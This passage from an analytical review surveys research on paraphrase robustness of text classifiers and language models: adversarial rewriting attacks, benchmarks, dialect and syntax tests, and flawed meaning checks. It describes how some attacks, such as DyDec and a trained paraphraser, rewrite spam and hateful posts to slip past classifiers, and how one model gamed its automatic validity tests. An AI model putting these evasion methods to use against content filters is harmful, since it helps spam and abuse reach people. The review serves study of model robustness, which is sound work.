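where V is the drop in probability defined above, η is a multiplier and α is an upper limit. The term δ equals 1 if the paraphrase passes every validity test and 0 if it fails any of them, so an invalid paraphrase earns nothing however badly it misleads the classifier. Another term penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The validity tests are automatic, and the model learned to exploit them by writing very short sentences and by softening reviews with words such as "although" and "nonetheless". Roth and colleagues added tests to stop both. During training, the model also inserted phone numbers, added stray punctuation and translated a word into French. In one almost purely syntactic change, it moved the phrase "however ambitious and well-intentioned" from the middle of a review to the end.

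The trained model generated 48 paraphrases of each test sentence. For 85.5% of film-review sentences and 88.1% of financial-news sentences, at least one paraphrase passed the automatic validity tests and changed the classifier's prediction. Before the extra training, the rates were 14.5% and 11.3% with the same model and method of generating text. On average, 19.6 of the 48 paraphrases succeeded for film reviews and 27.6 for financial news, so at least 41% and 58% of paraphrases changed the prediction.

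Attacks that swap individual words needed far more queries to do as well. On film reviews, the well-known TextFooler attack succeeded 67.7% of the time with an average of 52 queries, and the best attack in the comparison reached 93.9% with 976. But this comparison favors the trained paraphraser, because its count of 48 leaves out the queries used in training. Each training sentence required at least one query per round, and more during the periodic checks. Training a paraphraser therefore makes sense for attacking the same classifier many times, but not for getting one message past a filter.

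The success rates also fall considerably when people check the labels. In a small test on financial news, people gave the trained model's rewrites the original label only 59% of the time, compared with 100% for the untrained paraphraser and 50% for the strongest word-swapping attack. Multiplying the success rate by this figure, as with SCPN, lowers it from 88% to about 52%. That is still far above the untrained model's 11%, so the trained model did learn to find real weaknesses, but it also learned to change the correct label. Some of the published examples are doubtful too. For instance, "Where does one find Rider College?" becomes "How does one find Rider College?", which could be a request for directions rather than a location.

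Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, used a similar method but made more effort to vary the syntax. They trained their paraphraser only on pairs of sentences that shared no more than half their words and put the shared words in a substantially different order. Their reward is a weighted sum:

r = 0.5 · (1 − p(x′)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x′).

MI, or mutual implication, averages a language model's estimates of whether x entails x′ and whether x′ entails x. It takes word order into account, unlike the similarity model that filtered SCPN's rewrites. The score's weakness is that it adds MI to the measure of how well a rewrite fools the classifier, so an unrelated rewrite that fools the classifier completely scores 0.5, the same as a perfect paraphrase that doesn't fool it at all. Roth and colleagues' formula would give the unrelated rewrite zero.

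Kassem and Saad measured accuracy on the rewritten test sentences instead of a success rate. Across five classifiers from the BERT family, accuracy was 35% to 42% on their rewrites and 69% to 96% on SCPN's. An attack that rewrites text in another style, such as poetry or biblical prose, lowered it to between 28% and 37%. However, people who judged about a hundred of the film-review rewrites found that 72% of Kassem and Saad's kept the original sentiment, against 52% of SCPN's and 32% of the style attack's. With only 31 to 36 rewrites per method, the gap between the two paraphrasers could be partly due to chance. The style attack probably lowered accuracy more than the paraphrasers did because it changed the correct label more often.

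A typical rewrite from this model turned "william shatner as a pompous professor is the sole bright spot" into "the only bright spot of the movie is william shatner in a pompous professor". The model reordered the sentence, but it also replaced "sole" with "only" and "as" with "in", which makes no sense. If the classifier's prediction changes, any of these differences could be the cause.

### Attacks written by large language models

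General-purpose language models can paraphrase well without special training, so an attacker can ask one for rewrites. But these rewrites tend to change many things at once, and only some of the changes help the attack. TREPAT splits each rewrite into separate edits and tests them in combination. In one example from Przybyła and colleagues, a model changed "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused" and "discontent" to "unease". TREPAT can apply any of these edits alone, and it keeps the five best versions at each stage.

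TREPAT discards edits that only add or only delete words. These often come from a phrase that the language model has moved, and applying half of the move would damage the sentence. This precaution is reasonable, but it also removes most of the reordering, so the rewrites that TREPAT tests mainly replace words and short phrases.

Przybyła and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which submits the language model's complete rewrites of each passage, including any changes in order. The table shows how often each attack changed the prediction of a BERT classifier within 50 queries.

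| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, separate edits | TREPAT, whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

As in Przybyła's earlier study, Gemma wasn't reliably safer than BERT. With separate edits, its 7-billion-parameter version was harder to fool on fact-checking (34.1%) and news (12.8%), but slightly easier on propaganda (39.2%) and rumours (18.3%).

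Two linguists compared TREPAT's rewrites with those of the best word-replacement attack in each case. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT preserved the meaning better 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. This is only weak evidence that TREPAT preserves meaning well, because some of the competing rewrites changed basic facts. BERT-ATTACK changed "sleipnir has eight legs" to "six legs" and the date of a 1986 film to 1987. In fact-checking, such edits can make a true claim false, so a classifier that changes its answer may be correct.

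*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) attacks language models that classify text without training for the task. Its attack, Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), receives only the classifier's labels, so it uses other language models in place of the missing probabilities. One model generates a possible explanation for the label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original. If the rewrite fails, DyDec revises the explanation and instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds of feedback.

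The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two leading models of 2024. Against GPT-4o, DyDec succeeded on 47% and 52% of texts in two spam datasets, 65% of false news statements, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful or offensive posts. Against Llama, its success rates ranged from 61% to 100%. PromptAttack, an older method that asks a language model for fixed types of change without analysing each text, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model to write the paraphrases. When GPT-4o wrote the attacks on Llama, they succeeded 48% to 93% of the time. Running DyDec with GPT-4o cost about seven cents per text.

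However, Sultana and colleagues found that many of the rewritten insults were less aggressive than the originals. Spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and some false news statements gained invented scenarios that the similarity model did not detect. If a hateful post is no longer hateful after rewriting, the changed label is correct. The 97% figure therefore measures how often DyDec could produce an acceptable-looking version of a post, not how often it produced a valid adversarial example. The spam results are more worrying, because a spammer could put the links back in by hand.

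In finance, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, had GPT-4o rewrite sentences for two sentiment models, FinBERT and FinGPT. They used embedding similarity to keep the rewrites close in meaning while varying the syntax. A summary by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, gives flip rates of 30% for FinBERT and 22% for FinGPT on a standard collection of financial news. On two other datasets, FinBERT's flip rates were 54% and 50%, and FinGPT's were in the low forties. FinGPT was also more stable in Can Türetken's master's thesis on this kind of attack, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*. Its mean absolute error was up to 0.48, compared with 0.67 for FinBERT.

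Both models relied heavily on words such as "up", according to tommijohnsen. If a rewrite gives this year's profit and last year's without saying that profit rose, the classifier has to compare the two figures itself. This is a serious weakness in a financial model, but it has more to do with missing vocabulary and arithmetic than with grammar. GPT-4o also helped judge the quality of its own rewrites, so it may have approved some that lost part of the meaning.

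*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that first searches for words or fragments that mislead the classifier, then rewrites them as fluent, natural text. The reported success rate is 93.4% against financial models such as FinBERT. A high success rate for fluent paraphrases can therefore come from a search for misleading words.

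### Separating syntax from vocabulary

The table compares four of the attacks by what they require and what they change.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries per text | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEARs | Labels | None, once a rule is known | Single words and contractions |
| Roth and colleagues | Probabilities | 48, after training | Words and structure |
| TREPAT, separate edits | Probabilities | Up to 50 | Words and short phrases |
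| DyDec | Labels | Up to 8 rounds of feedback | Words and structure |

Attacks that can restructure a sentence have some of the highest success rates, but they can also replace more words and have more opportunities to lose the meaning. The two versions of TREPAT allow the fairest comparison, since they use the same language model, instructions, classifiers and query limit. Against BERT, whole rewrites beat separate edits on all four tasks. On propaganda, though, their average similarity to the original was only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for separate edits, so the extra successes may come as much from lost meaning as from new structure. None of these attacks keeps the content words fixed, so their success rates are weak evidence about structural invariance.

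## How often do ordinary rewordings flip predictions, and is it the syntax or the words?

An attack's success rate measures how often someone trying to fool a classifier succeeds. Most people reword sentences for other reasons, so to estimate how often ordinary rewordings flip predictions, researchers need rewrites that were not chosen for their effect on the classifier. These rewrites also allow a fairer comparison of syntax and vocabulary, because neither kind of change was searched for harder than the other.

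### Entailment problems in other words

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of this kind called PaRTE. In textual entailment, a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that the cost of security near a G8 summit "is expected to top $150 million", and the hypothesis is that more than $150 million will probably be spent.

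A paraphrasing program produced 14,400 rewrites of premises and hypotheses from three older collections. Verma and colleagues discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and crowd workers checked the rest for grammar and meaning. The researchers then removed 52 problems in which the rewording had changed the correct label, leaving 1,126 problems.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewordings | Predictions changed |
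|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% |
| Two-way LSTM | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% |
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% |

The first two models barely did better than guessing, so their instability isn't very informative. The other three changed their predictions on 8% to 10% of problems. BERT's accuracy rose slightly on the rewordings, even though it changed 107 predictions.

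RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its predictions when it had classified the original correctly, but 20.9% when it had classified the original incorrectly. This is probably because many of its wrong predictions had scores near the threshold. A broken rate counts only originals that the classifier got right, so it leaves out the least stable predictions.

As expected, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their predictions more often when both sentences were reworded than when only one was. The increase was 3.6 to 5.0 percentage points, but its size is uncertain because only 122 problems had two reworded sentences. PaRTE also can't separate the effects of syntax and vocabulary. Its filter on shared words removed any rewrite that only reordered the original, so most of the remaining rewrites must have changed some vocabulary.

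Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had crowd workers write the rewordings instead. The 1,000 original problems came from two tasks. In one, the model decides whether a new piece of information makes a conclusion more or less likely. In the other, it chooses the more plausible explanation for two events. One of the researchers checked every rewording, which left 7,782, or about eight per problem.

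Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a model gets two rewordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's rewordings that the model gets right, then

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E is the average over all problems. Suppose a model gets four out of five rewordings right on every problem. Its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is 68%. Another model might get every rewording right on four-fifths of the problems and every rewording wrong on the rest. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its consistency is 100%, so all its errors come from the problems themselves and none from the wording.

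RoBERTa's consistency was between 86% and 92% on the four datasets, so two rewordings of the same problem gave different results about 8% to 14% of the time, similar to its flip rate on PaRTE. On one dataset, its accuracy was 84.6% and its consistency was 90.1%. These figures imply that wording accounts for about 38% of the variance in whether RoBERTa was right, and differences between problems account for the rest.

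A high consistency score, like a low flip rate, doesn't show that a model is accurate. A bag-of-words model and an LSTM were both 100% consistent at choosing an explanation, but their accuracy was about 52%, roughly chance.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on 7,295 rewordings by paraphrasing programs. Its predictions were more consistent on these than on human rewordings in three of the four datasets. People had changed both the words and the grammar more than the programs did, so tests that rely on automatic paraphrases, including PaRTE, may underestimate how often human rewordings flip predictions. But people also changed the meaning more. Under the study's rules, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" is an acceptable rewording of "The man got a discount", because it supports the same conclusion. Added details like these may explain some of the extra inconsistency on human rewordings.

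Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on more text were more consistent, and most of the improvement came in the first 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). This fits the gap on PaRTE between the LSTM and BERT.

### Net accuracy and flips

Most studies of language models report only the change in accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on paraphrased multiple-choice questions from the ARC test than on the originals. Some wrong answers also became right, so the share of results that changed must have been larger than the drop in accuracy.

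Many predictions can flip even when accuracy barely changes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after a rewording, and 60 answers go from right to wrong while 44 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, a net loss of 16 correct answers, but 104 answers have changed between right and wrong. In a multiple-choice test, the model may also switch from one wrong option to another, which neither count includes.

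McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether a change in accuracy could be due to chance. It ignores the 896 questions whose results stayed the same. If the rewording was as likely to help as to hurt, the other 104 should split roughly evenly. With b answers going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Here the statistic is 16²/104, or about 2.5, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so this loss could easily be chance. If 16 answers had gone from right to wrong and none the other way, the net loss would have been the same, but the statistic would have been 16, significant even at the 0.1% level. The test therefore measures how lopsided the changes are, so a model can flip on a tenth of all questions and still show no significant loss.

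Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) report counts in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*. They trained small language models on the same material in English and in Spanish, then tested them on the easier ARC questions. They took a model's answer to be the option whose text it gave the highest probability. In a second round, they gave the model up to six wordings of each option and scored the option by its most probable wording.

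For the English model, 149 answers went from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points. For the Spanish model, 124 went from right to wrong and 126 from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points although about a tenth of its results changed. McNemar's statistic is 8.8 for the English model and 0.02 for the Spanish one.

The method picks the wording to which each model assigns the highest probability, so these rewordings are not a random sample. But it does this for both right and wrong options, and the examples show that small changes in wording can change an answer. In an ecology question, the English model chose the correct option after "parasite-host" became "parasitism". In another question, it chose correctly between "They slow down" and "They speed up", but wrongly between "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases".

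### Grammar rules from English dialects

The studies above mix changes of grammar and vocabulary. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) changed only the grammar, using 189 rules to turn standard American English into 50 other dialects. One rule produces "He speak English" and another "It's some food in the fridge". Rules for a dialect's obligatory features always apply, and rules for rarer features apply some of the time. An earlier version, *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), covered 11 features of African American English and also lowered models' scores.

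One test used CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. The rules changed only the questions. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Dialect of the questions | RoBERTa's score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | – |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 0.3 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 2.7 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 5.2 |
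| Indian | 76.1 | 5.7 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 13.0 |

The losses depend partly on how many questions the rules altered. They changed 1,726 of the 7,983 questions (21.6%) for Chicano English and 6,825 (about 85%) for Indian English. If the unaltered questions kept their scores, the loss per altered question was about 1.4 points for Chicano English and 6.7 for Indian English, or about five times as large. Averaged over all questions, the Indian English loss was 19 times as large. The per-question estimate is approximate because CoQA's questions form a conversation, so one error can cause another on a later, unaltered question.

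The share of altered questions also varies by dataset. In *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark for five dialects, the rules for Chicano English altered every item in a set of logic problems but only 35.5% of the items in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. An average over a whole dataset is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its items were altered.

The rules also produce errors. Native speakers fully accepted only 66.1% of the altered Indian English questions. After they corrected or removed the faulty changes, RoBERTa's performance drop shrank from 5.7 points to 4.1. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also notes that readers can take some negative sentences either at face value or as double negatives. A rule that adds a second negative word can therefore make the meaning ambiguous.

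Still, the ordinary model's 13-point drop on Singapore English, the biggest loss, probably came mainly from unfamiliar grammar rather than lost meaning. When Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions that the rules had converted to Singapore English, it scored 80.2 on the Singapore test, close to the ordinary model's 81.8 on standard English. The converted questions must therefore have kept most of the information needed to answer them. Syntax alone can lower scores substantially if it is unfamiliar enough.

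### Synonyms and grammar in 23 language models

Passives and other standard constructions are common in training text, so they might do less harm than dialect grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of such constructions directly with those of synonyms. They tested 23 language models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not OpenAI's or Google's largest commercial models.

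They used three benchmarks. MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and answering them is a form of classification because the model picks one of four options. For SQuAD, the model finds the answers to 1,000 questions in Wikipedia passages. AMEGA has 135 open questions about medical cases, and another language model marks the answers against clinical guidelines.

For the lexical version of each benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B was told to replace words with synonyms throughout each item while preserving the meaning and any technical terms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the main parts of each sentence, and a program checked which of eight grammatical changes were possible. For example, an active sentence could become passive if it had a subject and a direct object, the subject wasn't "it" and the main verb wasn't "have". Other changes included moving a question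 word and turning "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". If several changes were possible, the program picked one at random, and Llama then rewrote the sentence. Only the main clause could change.

The table shows the average loss across the 23 models.

| Benchmark | Measure | Loss from synonyms | Loss from grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
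| SQuAD | F1 score, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Guideline score, out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered accuracy for 22 of the 23 models (p < 0.001). The exception, Gemma-3-270M, scored 13.3% on the original questions, which is worse than guessing. Without the three weakest models, accuracy fell by an average of 8.7 points for synonym changes and 1.9 points for grammatical changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammatical structure.

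They also compared the models' rankings before and after each change, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. On MMLU, the rankings hardly changed, with τ at 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for grammar. They were less stable on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87). On SQuAD, the grammatical changes altered the ranking more than synonyms did, even though they lowered scores less. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, rose from 14th place to 9th after the grammatical changes. But many of the models were already nearly tied. Six in the middle of the list had F1 scores between 88.9 and 90.1, so a one-point difference could move a model several places.

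Larger models were not always more stable. On MMLU, the correlation between a model's size and its loss was 0.84 for synonyms and 0.72 for grammar, so larger models tended to lose more. They tended to lose less on SQuAD, where the correlations were −0.47 for synonyms and −0.79 for grammar, and on AMEGA, where the correlation for synonyms was −0.67.

I don't think the MMLU result shows that larger models are more fragile. Some of the smallest models were close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost 0.9 points. Among better models, size made little difference to the raw loss. Qwen3-4B fell by 9.7 points from 66.0%, and Qwen3-235B by 9.4 points from 85.5%. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the smaller model lost 24% and the larger one 16%.

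### Is the comparison fair?

One of the study's examples shows a problem with the synonyms, which can replace the name of a theory. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, but the lexical version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". The wrong options become "Equilibrium regulation", "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit".

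The question partly tests whether the reader knows the theory's name, which Llama removed despite instructions to keep technical terms. Someone who knows the theory could probably still work out the answer, but a model that gets the new version wrong hasn't necessarily failed at semantic invariance. The average loss of 7.72 points therefore partly reflects bad synonyms. Kostić and colleagues don't say how many items have this problem.

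The grammatical rewording of the same question is "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" Its four options are unchanged, because an option like "Hierarchy of needs" has no clause to rearrange. On MMLU, then, the synonyms could change both the questions and the answer options, while the grammatical rules often could change only the questions.

In some tests, accuracy depends heavily on how the answers are worded. When Janeiro and colleagues reworded only the correct option, using the version to which a model assigned the highest probability, the accuracy of models with 70 to 120 billion parameters rose by 5 to 9 points. Part of this effect comes from scoring answers by the probability of their exact text. A small English model beat its Spanish counterpart by 5.3 points under that method, but the two were level when they wrote their own answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues ask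 in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether sensitivity to paraphrase is largely a product of such evaluation methods. A model that only has to name an option might be less affected by odd wording.

SQuAD offers a better comparison in one respect, because Kostić and colleagues told Llama not to change the answer where it appeared in the passage. The passages also contain several sentences, which gave the grammatical rules more chances to apply. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.38 points and grammatical changes by 2.72, a much smaller gap than on MMLU. We would expect this if damaged answers caused the gap on MMLU, but it doesn't prove that they did, because SQuAD is a different task.

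The comparison also depends on how many questions the grammatical rules altered, which the study doesn't report. If they altered a share q of the MMLU questions and results on the rest didn't change, the average loss on the altered questions is 1.64/q points. That is 3.3 points if q is 50% and about 7.8 points if q is 21%. The second figure would match the loss from synonyms if the synonyms altered every question.

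We can estimate a rough minimum for q from the published significance levels. Gemma-3-4B scored 1.3 points lower on the grammatical version of MMLU, a net loss of about 200 questions. This drop was significant at the 1% level but not at the 0.1% level under McNemar's test, so the test statistic was below 10.83. That means at least 3,600 results changed, or 23% of the questions. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most randomness, so nearly all of these changes should come from questions that the rules had altered.

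The true share of altered questions is probably much higher than 23%, since many altered questions would have kept their results. The 23% minimum assumes that the standard form of the test was applied to all 15,858 questions, with no adjustment for testing 23 models. An adjustment would lower it. If these assumptions hold, the number of altered questions explains only part of the gap between synonyms and grammar. The assumptions also imply that the number of Gemma's answers that switched between right and wrong was about 18 times its small net loss.

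Two other studies suggest the opposite, that changing syntax flips more predictions than changing words. The SCPN attack of 2018 broke more examples than back-translation did, although it changed words as well as grammar. *PSF-Med*, the benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, provides better evidence because it sorts paraphrases by their main type of change and counts the flips for each. In every model tested, syntactic changes, such as switching from active to passive or reordering clauses, flipped more answers (10% to 15%) than synonyms did (6% to 8%).

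Changes in how a question was framed flipped more answers than changes to syntax or word choice. Rewordings such as "Can X be identified?" for "Is there X?" flipped 25% to 35% of answers. Framing also affects text-only models. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) found that many language models were more likely to answer yes when a question included an expression seeking agreement.

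The quality of the synonyms may explain why *PSF-Med* and Kostić and colleagues disagree. A typical lexical change in *PSF-Med* replaces "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", an established name for the same condition, whereas "ladder of necessities" is not an established name for anything. *PSF-Med* also used a language model to check every paraphrase, and kept only those that the model judged would have the same answer as the original for any possible X-ray. Synonyms chosen this carefully may well do less harm than a change of grammar. If so, the large loss on MMLU would be due more to the rewrites than to the models.

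## Do the rewritten sentences still mean the same, and must the label survive?

A bad synonym can spoil a benchmark question, as when "hierarchy of needs" became "ladder of necessities". The risk is greater in an attack, because the search tends to select rewrites that change the correct label. Most attack programs rely on a reference similarity model to reject these rewrites. If that model wrongly accepts one, the program counts it as a classifier error, even though it was the meaning check that failed.

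### Stricter tests for word substitution

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one successful TextFooler attack, a review saying that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" was changed to say that they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

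Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They set the pass mark at an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies often asked only how similar two texts were, and people may call two texts similar because only a few words differ.

They then kept TextFooler's search but made its tests stricter, with thresholds based on human ratings. Each new word needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the word it replaced, the whole text needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The table shows how often each version made BERT misclassify a text.

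| Dataset | Task | TextFooler | With stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Sentiment | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Entailment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Entailment | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Without that limit, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time. Removing the grammar checker instead changed the success rate by less than two percentage points.

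A strict threshold also rejects good rewrites, which leaves the search with fewer words to try, so these figures don't mean that four-fifths of TextFooler's successes were invalid. They do show that a success rate means little unless we know how strict the meaning test was. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but that advantage came from TextFooler's more lenient tests. When Morris and colleagues applied the same tests to both, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose tests and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

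### Attacks on the similarity model

If S(x, x′) is the similarity score and ε the threshold, an ordinary attack succeeds when

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that S is also a language model, so a rewrite can fool it. A second-order adversarial example is a rewrite that S accepts even though the meaning has changed, regardless of the classifier's prediction.

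In one entailment problem, the premise is that two bearded men sit side by side, and the hypothesis is "Two men are sitting down". The attack changed the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switched from entailment to contradiction. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a common reference model for sentence similarity, gave the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93. Published attacks have used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 with this model, so they would have accepted the rewrite as a paraphrase and counted this correct answer as an error.

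To find out how easily this happens, Morris attacked the similarity models directly, replacing at least three words with their antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score above a threshold. Morris also ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers, using the same similarity models and a range of thresholds. At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most successful attacks in the literature may expose real errors by the classifier.

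That conclusion is weakly supported. Nobody checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning, so some of the ordinary attack's successes may have been invalid. The antonym attack was also harder to carry out, because it needed three words with antonyms that fit the context, whereas an ordinary attack can change the meaning with a single bad synonym.

A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to syntactic attacks. Morris measured how well two similarity models separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases in PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning because the words are in a different order. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so guessing gives 0.5. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored 0.61 on PAWS and 0.83 on ordinary pairs of questions. BERTScore,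 a newer model, scored 0.66 and 0.76. Like the model that filtered SCPN's rewrites, both are poor at detecting when a rewrite swaps who did what to whom.

### What human readers make of the rewrites

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest human study of these attacks. Its 378 participants saw a mixture of original reviews and successful rewrites by nine word-replacement attacks, and nobody labelled both versions of the same review. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the rewrites, so the rewriting accounts for about 17 of the 28 points lost on the rewrites.

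People correctly labelled 55.4% of the rewrites by BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. They correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's rewrites, which is not significantly below their accuracy on the original sentences. BAE and CLARE both use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, so they can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits most of the same contexts.

A rewrite can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, so this result is compatible with TextFooler's poor rating for preserving meaning. Another of its rewrites changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The meaning is different, but most readers would probably still guess that the comment is positive. Such a rewrite is a valid adversarial example but weak evidence about semantic invariance.

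Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, studied whether people suspect that a computer has altered a text. Such suspicion matters for a fake review or a phishing email, which has to get past a filter and then convince a reader. On a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered), original film reviews averaged 2.05 and rewrites by four attacks averaged 2.42. These ratings had almost no correlation with eleven automatic measures of similarity to the original (between −0.14 and 0.02), so an attacker can learn very little from a high similarity score about whether readers will become suspicious.

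The same data suggest that some automatic measures are also poor guides to whether the label survives. Rewrites by BAE and TextFooler had nearly the same average BERTScore (0.984 and 0.986), although in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people correctly labelled 55% of BAE's rewrites and 86% of TextFooler's. The BLEURT scores did differ clearly, at 0.16 for BAE and 0.45 for TextFooler. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies attacked different classifiers and used partly different reviews.

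None of these four studies tested changes in grammatical construction. The first three covered only attacks that edit words. Tonni and colleagues also included an attack that introduces spelling mistakes, but deliberately left out SCPN and other paraphrase attacks. There is much less human evidence on syntactic rewrites. In the SCPN check, about 77% of judgements matched the original label, but no one relabelled the original sentences for comparison.

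More recently, in *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to make five kinds of rewrite, one of which was to switch between active and passive voice without changing any other words. People then judged 4,452 rewrites on whether they followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. The change of voice was the hardest. The models often rearranged the sentence without changing its voice, added synonyms or deleted content, and the judges disagreed more about these rewrites than about the others.

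Chataigner and colleagues also built an automatic filter for each kind of rewrite. People approved only 42.6% of the voice changes that the filter accepted, compared with 66.6% of the synonym changes and 88.7% of the preposition changes. A rewrite could fail just by including an extra synonym, so the rejected voice changes didn't all change the meaning. But a test set made this way would be a poor test of syntax, because so many of its "syntactic" rewrites would also contain other kinds of changes.

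### When grammar changes the meaning

Even if the rewriting program makes no mistakes, changing a sentence to the passive can change its meaning, although Bhagat and Hovy rank a change of voice among the strictest paraphrases. The clearest cases involve quantifiers, such as "every", "some" and "two". *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (2017), a handbook chapter, notes that a sentence with two quantifiers is often ambiguous. "Some man danced with every woman" can mean that one man danced with all the women, or that each woman danced with a man, but not necessarily the same one.

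The choice between active and passive can favour one reading of a sentence. Richards (2022), a linguist at MIT, compares "Everyone in this room speaks two languages" with "Two languages are spoken by everyone in this room". In a room of three people where one speaks English and Spanish, another Ukrainian and Polish, and the third Mandarin and Japanese, the active sentence is true if it means that each person is bilingual. The passive most naturally means that everyone shares the same two languages, which is false here. Richards allows that each sentence may have both readings, but considers the shared-language reading much clearer in the passive.

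Changing a sentence from active to passive can change the correct answer to an entailment problem. If everybody in the room shares two languages, then any two people there can talk to each other. That doesn't follow if each person speaks two languages but not necessarily the same two. A classifier that answers "entailed" for the passive and "not entailed" for the active may be following the most natural reading of each, so experimenters should have people label both versions before counting the difference as an error.

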